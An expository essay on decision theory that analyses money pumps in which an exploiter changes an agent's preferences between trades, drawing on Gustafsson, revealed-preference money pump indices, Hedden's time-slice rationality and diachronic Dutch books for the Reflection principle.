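# Money Pumps That Work by Changing the Agent's Preferences Between Trades

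## Money pumps and the assumption that preferences stay fixed

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with its original holding minus a payment, even though the agent accepts each trade willingly. The party that arranges the trades is the exploiter. Philosophers and economists use money pumps mainly to argue about rationality. They argue that if someone's preferences expose them to such a loss, something must be wrong with the preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), which defends this reasoning, traces the term to a 1965 work by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips, though the idea is ten years older. A Dutch book is a closely related idea, a set of bets or trades that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts all of them. Economists often use the two terms interchangeably.

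The standard money pump arguments assume that the agent's preferences stay fixed from the first trade to the last. But an exploiter may be able to change those preferences between trades. An induced preference shift is a change in an agent's preferences that another party causes.

### Preferences, prospects and four axioms

Someone who prefers one option to another considers it more desirable or more worth choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry treats preference as a comparative attitude, meaning that someone who prefers tea must prefer it to something else.

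The options an agent compares are prospects. Gustafsson defines a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes, where a final outcome is a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A lottery ticket is a prospect. So is a cup of coffee that is certain to arrive, because a prospect can have just one possible outcome.

Expected utility theory concerns how an agent ranks prospects. An agent satisfies it if some function u assigns a number (a utility) to every outcome such that the agent likes prospect X at least as much as prospect Y exactly when

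Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o)

Here the sums run over all final outcomes o, and p_X(o) is the probability of o in prospect X. Suppose a trip to Rome has utility 10 for someone, a trip to Paris 6 and staying at home 0. An even chance of Rome or home then has an expected utility of 5, so this person chooses the certain trip to Paris. For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms has a utility function of this kind.

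Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange violates it. This differs from indifference because an indifferent person would take the apple if a penny were added to it, while someone who cannot compare the two may still be unable to choose.

Transitivity requires that an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. Gustafsson gives the example of a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and cannot detect a difference of one lump of sugar. The drinker is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one.

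Independence requires that an agent who prefers X to Y also prefer a gamble between X and some third thing Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X. For example, a traveller who prefers Rome to Paris should prefer a coin toss between Rome and staying home to a coin toss between Paris and staying home.

The continuity axiom rules out infinite gaps in preference. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z must be better than Y, and another must be worse. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to death, violates the axiom if they would refuse any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar.

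An agent's preferences are coherent at a moment if they satisfy these axioms at that time. The axioms apply only to preferences the agent holds at the same time, so they don't constrain how Monday's preferences relate to Tuesday's.

*There are no coherence theorems* stresses that deriving a utility function from the axioms is mathematics and does not involve exploitation. Showing that a rational agent ought to satisfy the axioms takes a separate argument, and Gustafsson uses money pumps to make it. He claims to have money-pump arguments for the first three axioms, but only something close to one for Continuity.

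### The dean and the three contracts

The first published example comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, who say that Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation inspired it. In Gustafsson's retelling, a candidate for a university post considers three contracts in the dean's office. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000.

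The candidate prefers A to B because the higher rank is worth more to him than $500. He prefers B to C for the same reason. But C pays $1,000 more than A, which is enough to outweigh rank, so he prefers C to A. His preferences therefore form a cycle, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, where "≻" means "is preferred to".

The candidate starts with contract A, the full professorship. The dean hints that the assistant professorship, contract C, might be available for a payment, and the candidate pays $20 to switch. The dean then mentions the associate professorship, contract B, which the candidate prefers to C, and collects another $20. Finally, the dean offers to exchange B for A, and the candidate pays a third $20. He now has contract A again and $60 less. His preferences have not changed, so the dean can repeat the trades.

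The story needs only one payment. If the candidate makes the first two swaps for free and pays a small sum for the last, he still ends up with A⁻, which is contract A minus that sum, when he could have kept A. Gustafsson thinks the candidate can't escape by refusing ever to pay for a swap, because anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so must be willing to give up some sum, perhaps a minute one, to get it.

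Cyclic preferences can come from respectable motives. Another of Gustafsson's coffee drinkers takes less sugar whenever she can't taste the difference, so she prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. A committed democrat who always sides with the majority can also have cyclic preferences, if the voters split into three equal blocs that rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB.

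In the version by Davidson and colleagues, a department head has taken two payments of $25 from a "Mr. S." and is proposing a third deal when the scene breaks off. They argue that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally, since whichever post he picks, he prefers another one. Their case does not rest on the money he loses. Gustafsson does base his argument on the loss, and his main premise is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. He adds that a person's rationality should not depend on the luck of never meeting someone who offers such trades. The trades therefore only have to be possible, and his argument doesn't depend on how often anyone really loses money this way.

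### What the agent knows

The word "knowingly" imposes two conditions. Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, including every later offer, and that the exploiter not rely on knowing anything about what will happen that the agent doesn't know. If a man sells a painting to a dealer who knows that its price will triple next week, he has made a bad deal, but this doesn't show that his preferences are disordered. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) impose the same conditions in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. Gustafsson also mentions a variant from the philosopher Briggs, which tests whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects, whatever else the exploiter may know.

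These conditions make the argument fairer and also harder to win, because an agent who knows what is coming can plan. The candidate in the story did not plan. He judged each offer as if it were the only one he would ever get, which decision theorists call myopic choice. They distinguish three more thoughtful ways of choosing:

- Naive choice means choosing the plan that looks best now without asking whether one will later depart from it.
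- Sophisticated choice means predicting one's later choices by backward induction, that is, by reasoning from the last decision back to the first, and choosing now in the light of those predictions.
- Resolute choice means adopting a plan and following it even when later preferences favour departing from it.

Naive planning does not protect the candidate from the pump. He may reasonably plan to make two swaps and stop at B. But once he holds B, he can no longer keep A for free, the third offer looks like an improvement, and he takes it.

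Sophisticated choice does save him. He begins with the last visit and sees that if he held B he would pay to get A back. Accepting B on the second visit therefore really means ending with A and three payments gone. He would rather keep C, so he would refuse the second offer. On the first visit, then, the real choice is between keeping A and paying $20 for C. He prefers C even at that price, makes one trade and stops. He has bought something he wanted, and the dean has no pump. (Other sequences of offers work even on an agent with this much foresight, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed one of them.)

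A resolute candidate could decide at the outset to refuse everything and stick to that decision. Gustafsson rejects this defence, mainly because the candidate would have to act against what he prefers, all things considered, at the time.

### The ranking that never moves

All of this reasoning assumes that the candidate ranks the contracts the same way on every visit. Gustafsson explicitly describes the preferences as "held constant throughout" the decision problem. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also assume they are stable, so someone who has just swapped A for C still prefers B to C.

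The argument needs the assumption that preferences stay fixed because it infers cyclic preferences from three accepted trades, and that inference fails if the preferences changed between trades. Suppose a candidate cares mostly about salary on Monday, wants a balance of salary and rank on Tuesday, and cares mostly about rank on Wednesday. He might accept the same three offers and pay the same $60 without having cyclic preferences on any of the three days.

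In 1955, Davidson and colleagues addressed the objection that a person might reasonably rank things differently at different times. One of their two responses was that a change in valuation can count as a change in the alternatives. The full professorship on Monday and the full professorship on Wednesday are then different items, and the apparent cycle becomes an ordinary ranking of four things. This preserves the transitivity axiom, but the candidate still loses money.

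Their other answer was to suggest treating preferences as dispositions that persist over a period, with particular choices as evidence for them. If a choice and a preference were the same thing, each of Mr. S.'s choices might follow from a rational ranking that lasted only for that moment, and nobody could ever establish how a person ranks more than two alternatives. On their view, Mr. S.'s choices are evidence of irrationality, assuming his preferences stayed fixed. Davidson and colleagues would reconsider the verdict if they learned that he had changed his mind about A and C after his first two choices.

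Gustafsson also uses constancy to answer Brian Hedden's comparison of money pumps with the Prisoner's Dilemma. His reply, in note 28, relies on constancy giving every time-slice of the agent the same preferences. A time-slice is the agent at one moment, treated as a separate chooser.

In note 29, Gustafsson answers a more direct objection from Anand, Hansson and Nozick, who each argued that agents must be free to revise their preferences, so a candidate who notices what the dean is doing can change his mind and stop paying. Gustafsson grants that revising one's preferences seems in no way irrational, but he denies that this answers the argument. The argument is directed at preferences with a certain structure, and if the candidate has to give up his cyclic preferences to keep his money, then the argument against them has succeeded. Hansson had also suggested that the appearance of new options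 changes the preferences. Gustafsson replies that in his cases the agent knows the whole problem beforehand, so none of the options are new to him.

He returns to the point when he discusses agents who adopt a plan and revise their preferences to fit it. He argues that such revision is an extra option that was not in the original problem, and that once it is included, one can attach a cost to it high enough that the agent declines it. He is not worried either by the finding of Arkes and colleagues that real people do not let themselves be pumped repeatedly, because those who change their preferences to stop the losses seem to him to have learned the lesson.

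The reply is convincing against the objection as Anand, Hansson and Nozick put it. But their objection concerns an agent that starts with cyclic preferences and changes them itself to avoid the loss. Suppose instead that the candidate starts with a coherent ranking, and the dean changes it between visits so that each new offer looks attractive. The revision now makes the loss possible, and the candidate has no cycle to give up. The knowledge conditions may also fail, since a dean who intends to change the candidate's mind may know something about Wednesday's preferences that the candidate does not know on Monday.

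A dean with enough time could change the candidate's preferences in several ways. He could use persuasion, talking to the candidate before each visit and praising first the salary of the junior post and later the standing of the senior one. He could use habituation, letting the candidate work for a term under each contract and grow attached to it. Or he could use recommendation, choosing which posts, salaries and careers the candidate sees, so that the candidate's ranking drifts without the dean arguing for anything. Software that selects what people read, watch and buy can also use recommendation in this way.

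## How a change of preference between trades produces a loss

A dean who can change the candidate's preferences needs fewer contracts than one who exploits cyclic preferences. A cycle requires at least three options, because nobody can strictly prefer A to B and B to A at the same time. But a person can prefer B to A and later prefer A to B, so two options are enough when preferences change.

### Two goods, two trades

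Suppose an agent owns good A, which it values at $10, and an exploiter owns good B, which the agent values at $14. The exploiter offers B in exchange for A and a $3 fee. The agent would give up $13 of value and receive $14, so it accepts. The exploiter then persuades the agent to value A at $14 and B at $10, and offers to swap back for another $3. The agent again gains $1 by its new valuation, so it accepts.

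| Step | Worth of A to the agent | Worth of B to the agent | Agent holds | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 | $14 | A | $0 |
| First swap | $10 | $14 | B | $3 |
| Persuasion | $14 | $10 | B | $3 |
| Second swap | $14 | $10 | A | $6 |

The agent ends with A, as it began, but has lost $6. Its preferences were coherent at every moment, because at each step it ranked its options by total dollar value, and such a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

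By both valuations, the agent would also have done better to refuse both trades than to accept both. By the first, it could have kept $10 of value and now has $4. By the second, it could have had $14 and now has $8. The difference is $6 either way, because the agent holds the same good whether it refuses or accepts both trades, and the good's value cancels out. The two $1 gains can't be added together, since the agent measured them on different scales.

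To put this generally, write v₁ for the agent's valuation at the first trade and v₂ for its valuation at the second. The agent accepts both fees, f₁ and f₂, if

f₁ < v₁(B) − v₁(A)  and  f₂ < v₂(A) − v₂(B)

So each fee must be smaller than the gap in value at the time of the trade. Adding the two conditions gives an upper limit on the total:

f₁ + f₂ < [v₁(B) − v₁(A)] + [v₂(A) − v₂(B)]

If the valuation never changes, the right-hand side is zero and the exploiter can't make a profit. In the example it is $4 + $4 = $8, the total change in the gap between the goods, from B being worth $4 more to the agent to A being worth $4 more. The size of the shift therefore limits what the exploiter can take in two trades. The shift doesn't have to be symmetrical. If the exploiter leaves B at $14 and persuades the agent to value A at $18, the agent will accept the same fees.

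Changing someone's mind usually costs something, in time, advertising or staff. The first trade needs no persuasion because the agent already prefers B. The second trade needs one shift, and every further trade needs one more. If each fee is f and each shift costs the exploiter k, then n trades earn

n·f − (n − 1)·k

Each trade after the first earns the exploiter f − k, the fee minus the cost of a shift, so it is worth continuing only while the fee exceeds that cost. With a fee of $3 and a shift that costs $2, two trades earn $4 and ten earn $12. If a shift costs $4, two trades still earn $2, but an exploiter who is equally happy to hold A or B would do better to stop after the first trade and keep the $3.

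The dean in the original story has no such cost, because his candidate's preferences already form a cycle. If an exploiter works by persuasion, k may also rise as the agent grows suspicious, and f may fall as the agent gets poorer and less willing to pay.

### Selling a good and buying it back

The pump also works with a single good. Suppose the agent owns a bicycle that is worth $10 to it, and the exploiter buys the bicycle for $11. The exploiter then gets the agent to value the bicycle at $16 and sells it back for $15. The agent ends up with the same bicycle and $4 less. The loss must be less than $6, the amount by which the agent's valuation rose.

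In this version, the agent's ranking of goods stays the same, but how much money the bicycle is worth to it changes. At first it would rather have $13 than the bicycle, and later it would rather have the bicycle than $13. If it also owns a guitar worth $50 to it and a lamp worth $5, it ranks the guitar above the bicycle and the bicycle above the lamp throughout. Someone who checked only how the agent ranks its possessions would miss the change.

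The exploiter takes more risk here than in the swap. It pays $11 before it has changed the agent's valuation, and if the persuasion fails, it owns a bicycle that the agent will buy back only for $10 or less. In the swap, a failed persuasion leaves the exploiter with A and a $3 fee. The exploiter can avoid the risk by selling first. It sells the bicycle for $15 to an agent who values it at $16, persuades the agent to value it at $10, and buys it back for $11. That agent starts and ends without a bicycle and also loses $4.

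### Sales that don't bring the buyer back

Sellers who raise a buyer's valuation usually have no interest in lowering it again. Suppose a shop has a lamp that cost it $8, and a customer would pay $10 for it. An advertisement raises the customer's valuation to $16, and the shop sells the lamp for $15. This is one-way extraction rather than a money pump, because the shop makes a profitable sale after raising the customer's valuation but doesn't return the customer to the starting point.

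It takes more argument to show that the customer lost than to show that the victim of a money pump did. By her old valuation the customer overpaid by $5, but by her new one she gained $1. Anyone who says she lost must therefore argue that the old valuation is the one that counts, perhaps because the advertisement was misleading. The victim of a pump has lost by both valuations, so nobody has to choose between them.

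In a money pump, the agent pays for a series of trades that return her to what she started with. A clothing company might persuade a customer every autumn that last year's coat looks dated and sell her a new one. She pays each time, but she keeps the coats, so this is not a pump. It would be one if she handed in her old coat with each payment and, after a few years, received the first coat back. The company would then need no new stock, because it could keep trading the same few coats.

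### What the exploiter changes

An exploiter can change how likely the agent thinks an outcome is, or how much the agent wants it. Suppose A is a comfortable bicycle and B is a fast one. The exploiter could reverse the agent's preference between them by giving it true information, giving it a false belief, changing its taste, or changing which of its several goals is active.

An exploiter who uses true information waits until the agent has B, then reveals that B's gears wear out within a year while A's last for ten. The agent still wants the same things from a bicycle but now has a better estimate of which one provides them. If the exploiter knew about the gears all along, this breaks Gustafsson's condition that the exploiter must not know more than the agent about what will happen. This method is also hard to repeat, because each fact works only once and a third trade would require another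 true fact that favours B.

The exploiter can also create a false belief by making the same claim about the gears when it is untrue, which makes the trades fraud. Lies are easier to supply than facts, so this pump can run longer, but it works only if the agent doesn't check the claims. If somebody tells the agent the truth, its valuation should return to what it was before the lie.

A change of taste would remain after that correction. In such a case, the agent knows everything relevant about both bicycles and comes to care more about comfort, perhaps after the exploiter has lent it a comfortable one for a month. Adaptive preferences, which shift in favour of what the agent already has or consumes, are also changes of taste.

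Finally, the agent may have wanted both speed and comfort all along, and choose according to which one it is thinking about. Suppose that when it is thinking about speed, A is worth $10 to it and B is worth $14, and that when it is thinking about comfort, these values are swapped. The exploiter can then sell it B by mentioning Saturday's race, and sell it A again by mentioning its bad back. The exploiter doesn't have to teach the agent anything or give it a new taste, so this kind of shift could cost very little and be easy to reverse. By the profit condition, the pump can run for longer when shifts cost less.

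These cases can be hard to tell apart in practice because the person would make the same trades in both. Someone who comes to prefer the comfortable bicycle after a month may have acquired a new taste or learned what they had always enjoyed.

### Preferences over whole histories

One might reply that the agent hasn't lost anything because it got what it paid for along the way. Consider a woman who likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays. She owns one shirt at a time and pays $1 every Saturday and every Monday to exchange it. After a week she has her red shirt again and $2 less, which looks just like the pump with A and B. But if her preferences are over whole histories, meaning complete accounts of what she wears each day and what she pays, they never change. She prefers a week with a green weekend to a week all in red, even if it costs her $2.

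The reply is right about the shirts, but it doesn't hold for the agent with goods A and B. At the first trade, keeping A is worth $10 to that agent, and having B permanently is worth $11 after a $3 fee. Having B for a while and then returning to A is worth $4 after $6 in fees, plus whatever the temporary use of B adds. The agent would pay at most $4 to have B permanently instead of A, so it is hard to see how having B temporarily could be worth $6. It could be if the agent already wanted to be rid of B later, as the woman wants to be rid of the green shirt by Monday. The reply therefore holds when the original preference included the wish to switch back and the time with the other good was worth the fees.

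Trading in dated tickets shows the difference between a preference that depends on the day and a preference that changes between trades. Suppose that on Thursday the woman holds a ticket for a red shirt next Monday. She prefers green at weekends, but this gives her no reason to exchange the ticket on Thursday or Saturday, because she always prefers red for Mondays. Now suppose that an exploiter persuades her on Thursday that green would be better for Monday and charges her $1 to exchange the ticket. On Saturday the exploiter persuades her back and charges another $1. She has the same ticket as before and $2 less, and because Monday hasn't come yet, she has had no benefit from the exchanges that could justify the payments.

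Gustafsson points out that if there are no restrictions on how finely one may distinguish outcomes, the requirements of rationality are compatible with any sequence of choices, since some finer description will remove any violation. For example, a defender could describe the histories in still more detail and say that the agent has always preferred a green ticket after hearing the first speech and a red ticket after hearing the second. Gustafsson proposes to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between having one for certain and having the other for certain. Under this rule, a green shirt on Saturday and a green shirt on Monday can count as different outcomes, because it is not irrational to care which day one wears it. A red ticket with a speech beforehand and a red ticket without one seem to be the same outcome, unless the agent cares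 about the speech itself.

Gustafsson also applies the rule to people who care about being exploited. Someone might refuse the last trade in a pump because accepting it would complete the pump. He thinks this is irrational, because by then the person has already lost the chance to keep A for free, and that loss is a sunk cost. This claim is more debatable than the point about speeches, since many people would pay to avoid being made a fool of, and they aren't obviously making a mistake. But an agent with that preference would refuse the final trade, so the preference can't explain why the agent in the example accepted it.

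### What purchases reveal

So far the agent's valuations have been given, but economists who study real shoppers have to infer preferences from purchases and prices alone. In revealed preference theory, a shopper who buys bundle x when bundle y costs no more reveals that they like x at least as much as y. If y was strictly cheaper, they reveal a strict preference for x. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids a chain of these preferences from x₁ to xₙ if the shopper also revealed a strict preference for xₙ over x₁.

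Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure how badly a shopper violates the axiom by how much money someone could extract. Suppose a shopper buys x at prices p and x′ at prices p′. An arbitrageur could buy each bundle in the period when the shopper wants the other one, and then sell the shopper what they want at current prices. The profit is

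mp = p · (x − x′) + p′ · (x′ − x)

where p · x is the cost of bundle x at prices p. The money pump index is this profit as a share of what the shopper spent.

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026) give an example in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*. A consumer buys one unit of the first good and two of the second when their prices are $1 and $2. Later the prices are $2 and $1, and the consumer buys two units of the first good and one of the second. Each bundle costs $5 when the consumer buys it, and each time the other bundle would have cost $4. The arbitrageur makes $1 each time, or $2 in total, which is 20% of the consumer's spending.

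These purchases could come from someone with incoherent preferences or from someone whose tastes changed. The consumer may have especially liked the second good in the first period and the first good in the second period, and chosen sensibly both times. Or the consumer may have had stable tastes but been wrong about the prices. Lanier and colleagues study consumers of this kind, such as people who go by outdated prices. If the consumer in the example believed in each period that the other period's prices applied, they bought more of whatever seemed cheaper. The receipts are identical in all three cases, and they would also be identical whether a seller changed the consumer's tastes or the tastes changed by themselves.

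Echenique and colleagues applied their index to two years of food purchases by 494 households at four grocery stores in a large city in the American Midwest. They found that 396 households violated GARP, but mostly by small amounts. The index was typically about 6% of food spending, or roughly $12.80 in an average month. They could not rule out that the households were fully rational and that the violations came from errors in the recorded prices, mainly because shoppers used coupons. (Their test leans towards this result by construction. They had to cut the assumed size of the errors to a fifth before it rejected even 5% of the violations.)

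They also consider whether changing tastes could explain the violations. They show that a shopper who switches between two utility functions can violate the axiom even when prices barely move, and that the money pump cost grows with the difference between what the shopper would buy under each function. They therefore argue that unstable preferences would produce a large index, and take the small index in their data as evidence that tastes were stable.

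This inference is weaker than it looks because, in their own derivation, the cost also depends on how much prices change. Even a complete reversal of taste gives a small index if prices stay nearly the same. If the goods the shopper has come to like also become cheaper, there may be no violation, because the purchases look like an ordinary response to lower prices.

Echenique and colleagues' test with ice cream has this problem. People buy more ice cream in summer, so if their tastes change with the seasons, the index should be higher between summer and winter than between two off-peak seasons. It was 1.52% between summer and winter and 2.16% between winter and spring, which shows no sign of a seasonal effect. But the researchers acknowledge that grocery prices tend to be lower when demand peaks, which could hide a real change in taste.

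A record with no violations isn't strong evidence of coherent preferences either. Echenique and colleagues simulated shoppers who had no preferences and chose at random within the real households' budgets, and only three or four out of 494 violated the axiom.

Lanier and colleagues use a broader measure, the total money pump. An arbitrageur sells the consumer every bundle the consumer wants, but is free to buy the same bundles in a different order. If the consumer buys bundle xᵗ at prices pᵗ in each period t, and the arbitrageur buys bundle x^σ(t) instead, the profit is

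MP = Σ pᵗ · (xᵗ − x^σ(t))

The total money pump is the arbitrageur's profit from the best possible reordering. It provably equals the smallest amount of utility, measured in money, that the consumer can have wasted. To find that amount, one takes every well-behaved utility function, works out how far the consumer fell short of the best choices under it, and keeps the lowest figure. If prices and purchases follow a stable random pattern, an arbitrageur who knows only how often each price and each bundle occurs can, in the long run, earn as much per period as one with perfect foresight.

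The theorem shows that the measure assumes each utility function in the comparison covers the whole record. In the example with two goods, any single utility function implies that the consumer wasted at least $2, but two functions, one for each period, can explain the purchases with no waste. An observer can't tell from the data which description is right, because any record can be explained by assuming a new utility function for every purchase.

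Experiments can help distinguish incoherent preferences from changing ones. An experimenter could offer someone the same few choices repeatedly within an hour, at fixed prices and without trying to persuade them. If the person's choices kept forming the same cycle, incoherent preferences would explain this better than a series of preference changes that happened to repeat. If the choices were consistent until a salesman spoke to the person, and then consistently reversed, an induced preference shift would be more likely. In both cases the observer needs to know what happened between the choices, which a list of purchases and prices doesn't show.

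## Whether the loss shows that the agent is irrational

Suppose an observer does know that the agent ranked the goods coherently on both occasions and that an exploiter reversed the ranking in between. The agent now has the good it started with and $6 less. Neither swap looks foolish by itself, since each brought the agent something it valued more than what it gave up. Gustafsson's main premise, that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free, might still seem to imply that the agent is irrational. But if the agent made a mistake, the mistake lies in the two choices taken together, and philosophers disagree about whether the requirements of rationality apply to choices taken together.

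### The Russian nobleman

In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, Hedden (2015) argues that such losses don't show that the agent is irrational. On his view, what people rationally ought to do depends on what they believe and prefer at the time, and a series of rational choices can end badly.

One of his examples comes from Derek Parfit. A twenty-year-old Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist and knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at sixty. Today he can sign a binding contract to give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. Whether or not he signs, he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes at sixty. The two donations would cancel each other out, so at both ages he would rather make neither than both.

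| Gives to the left | Gives to the right | His ranking at 20 | His ranking at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Best | Worst |
| No | No | Second | Second |
| Yes | Yes | Third | Third |
| No | Yes | Worst | Best |

The nobleman does better by signing at twenty and by donating at sixty, whatever he does at the other age. So he makes both donations and loses his whole inheritance for nothing. Hedden points out that this is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two time-slices. In the ordinary version, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither betrayed the other. Few people conclude that the prisoners are irrational, and Hedden thinks we should judge the young and the old nobleman the same way.

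Suppose we add an exploiter to the story, a fundraiser who works for both parties. The fundraiser signs up the young nobleman, spends the next forty years converting him, and takes a commission on each donation. The nobleman has then paid $100,000, and the political balance is the same as if he had donated nothing.

The nobleman's loss is harder to avoid than the loss in the pump with goods A and B. In that pump, an agent who refuses the first swap never acquires B and has nothing to swap back, so an agent that foresaw the persuasion would refuse. The nobleman foresees everything, and it doesn't help him, because the chance to give to the right will come whether or not he signs. (Hedden assumes that the young man has no way to bind his older self. If he had one, he would use it.)

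One could still say that he ought not to make both donations. But then he ought to sign, he ought to donate at sixty, and he ought not to do both, so whatever he does, he does something wrong. Some philosophers would infer that his preferences must be irrational. Hedden rejects the claim that he ought not to do both. He argues that a person's options at any moment are just the decisions they can make at that moment. "Ought" is supposed to guide people, and it can't guide them to do something that isn't in their power. At twenty, the nobleman can decide whether to sign but not what he will do at sixty, and he can never choose or refuse the two donations as a pair.

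This general position, which philosophers call time-slice rationality, holds that all the basic requirements of rationality apply to a person at a single time. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?*, explains its appeal by considering what advice a person can use. Someone who has forgotten yesterday's plan can't use the advice "Follow the plan you made yesterday." A person can use "Follow the plan you believe you made yesterday," but that refers only to what the person believes now.

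### Why note 28 doesn't help here

Gustafsson replies to Hedden, in note 28, that a Prisoner's Dilemma needs players with different preferences. In Gustafsson's cases, all the time-slices have the same preferences, so one would expect them to be able to avoid a loss that none of them wants. He adds that they shouldn't have trouble coordinating, because they act one after another and each knows what the earlier ones chose.

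This is a good reply for the cases he has in mind, but it doesn't work once an exploiter changes the agent's preferences. The nobleman wants opposite things at twenty and at sixty. Knowing what he did at twenty doesn't help him at sixty, since he then prefers to donate either way. In the pump with A and B, the agent knows at the second trade that it has just paid $3 for B, but it pays to undo the trade because it now prefers A.

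Gustafsson also considers the objection that the agent can't be blamed for missing the better sequence of choices, because at the outset it can't make its later self carry that sequence out. He replies that he is criticizing the structure of the agent's preferences, not its first choice, and that the agent can't secure the better sequence precisely because its preferences are cyclic. The agent with A and B can't secure the better sequence either, but its preferences aren't cyclic. The obstacle is that somebody is going to change them. This doesn't undermine Gustafsson's argument, since he only set out to show that certain structures of preference are irrational. But extending it to an agent whose preferences were coherent at each trade requires a further premise about how preferences should relate over time.

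### Bets against a change of opinion

Philosophers who study belief have tried to supply a premise of that kind. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. If P is a person's credence now and P′ is their credence at some later time, Reflection requires that

P(A | P′(A) = r) = r

Supposing that you will later give claim A a credence of r, you should give it a credence of r now. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, describes this as treating your future self as an expert. It follows that your credence now should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is.

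Van Fraassen defended Reflection by showing that anyone who violates it is open to a Dutch book. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, works through an example from David Christensen, adapted here to a football match. A woman thinks there is a 1/5 chance that by Friday her credence that her team will win will have fallen to 1/2 or lower. She thinks such a fall would be a mistake. Her current credence in a win, conditional on such a fall, is 3/4, but Reflection allows at most 1/2.

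On Monday a bookmaker sells her two bets that are fair by her own credences. One costs $1 and pays $5 if her credence falls. The other costs $15 and pays $20 if the team wins, but it is cancelled and her $15 refunded if her credence doesn't fall. If it does fall, the bookmaker returns on Friday and pays her $10 for her promise to pay him $20 if the team wins. She now considers $10 a fair price or better for that promise.

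| By Friday | Bet on her own credence | Bets on the match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her credence falls | +$4 | −$5 | −$1 |
| Her credence doesn't fall | −$1 | $0 | −$1 |

The bets on the match work like the bicycle trades, in which an exploiter sells the agent a bicycle at a high price and buys it back at a low one. The agent buys a claim to $20 for $15, then sells an identical claim for $10 after her credence has dropped. The bet on her own credence protects the bookmaker from a loss if her credence doesn't drop.

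Most philosophers nevertheless find Reflection implausible, as Michael Rescorla reports in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. The best-known counterexample is Christensen's imaginary drug LSQ, which makes people almost certain that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they are about to take it shouldn't believe beforehand that they can fly.

A counterexample from Patrick Maher is closer to what an exploiter does. You are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and you know he is eloquent enough to convince you completely of whatever he says. Under Reflection, you should be certain of heads now, supposing Persi will convince you that the coin landed heads. But there is a 10% chance that he is guessing, and half of his guesses will be wrong, so Briggs puts the right credence at 0.95. She derives this from a corrected principle, which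 reduces the later credence by the amount you expect it to overstate the evidence, here 0.05.

Trusting Persi only to degree 0.95 is sensible, but it exposes you to a Dutch book. By Briggs's formula, the sure loss per dollar staked is the chance of being convinced of heads, 0.5, times the 0.05 gap between your trust and complete trust. On $100 bets, you would lose $2.50 however the coin landed. You could avoid the loss by trusting Persi completely, but that would be foolish. So at least some people who face a guaranteed loss over time have done nothing irrational, and are exposed only because they know someone can change their minds.

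A version of Reflection for preferences would be even less attractive. It would require the young nobleman to value right-wing causes now because he will value them at sixty. The coin's landing at least settles whether a later belief about it was better than an earlier one, but no comparable fact settles whether a fast bicycle is better than a comfortable one.

### One person or two

Christensen himself denied in 1991 that a Dutch book spread over time reveals any fault. As Briggs reports his argument, a Dutch book shows that some beliefs are inconsistent with each other. Holding them all at once is a defect, but holding some on Monday and others on Friday is like one person believing something and a second person denying it.

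Suppose Ann's credence in rain tomorrow is 3/4 and Ben's is 1/2. A bookmaker sells Ann a $20 bet on rain for $15 and buys the same bet from Ben for $10. If it rains, Ann gains $5 and Ben loses $10. If it stays dry, Ann loses $15 and Ben gains $10. Together they lose $5 either way, but neither has to be irrational, because reasonable people can disagree about the weather. Christensen argues that a person who changes their mind between bets may be in the same position as Ann and Ben.

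The argument carries over easily to goods. If Ann prefers B to A and Ben prefers A to B, a trader can collect $3 from each of them by passing the goods back and forth, and no one would call either of them confused. (Ann and Ben would each have got something for their money, though, while the agent in the pump pays both fees and ends up with the good it started with.)

Briggs finds Christensen's reply tempting but wrong. People use their beliefs to draw inferences and make plans, and both take time. Someone who manages their beliefs well should have earlier and later selves that fit together better than two strangers do. She doesn't want to forbid people from changing their minds, but she thinks they should not adopt policies for revising their beliefs in ways that are senseless or unsupportable by their present standards.

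The best argument for norms of rationality across time is that they would help people carry out long-term plans. A person who expected to reverse their goals at random every night could hardly save money, train for a profession or keep a promise. But such a norm applies to the person's own policy for changing their mind, so someone whose mind another party changes doesn't obviously violate it, unless their policy allowed the change.

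Briggs also distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt, either of which a Dutch book can reveal. People are incoherent if they believe both a claim and its denial, and self-doubting if they believe that they do so. Self-doubters may have excellent evidence for their doubt. Briggs thinks the Dutch book for Reflection reveals only self-doubt. She thinks people are really incoherent if they violate conditionalization, the rule that after learning E, one's credence in A should equal one's earlier credence in A supposing E. An agent who expects a salesman to talk it into a worse taste resembles the self-doubter, since it may be right about its weakness and have nothing wrong with its present preferences.

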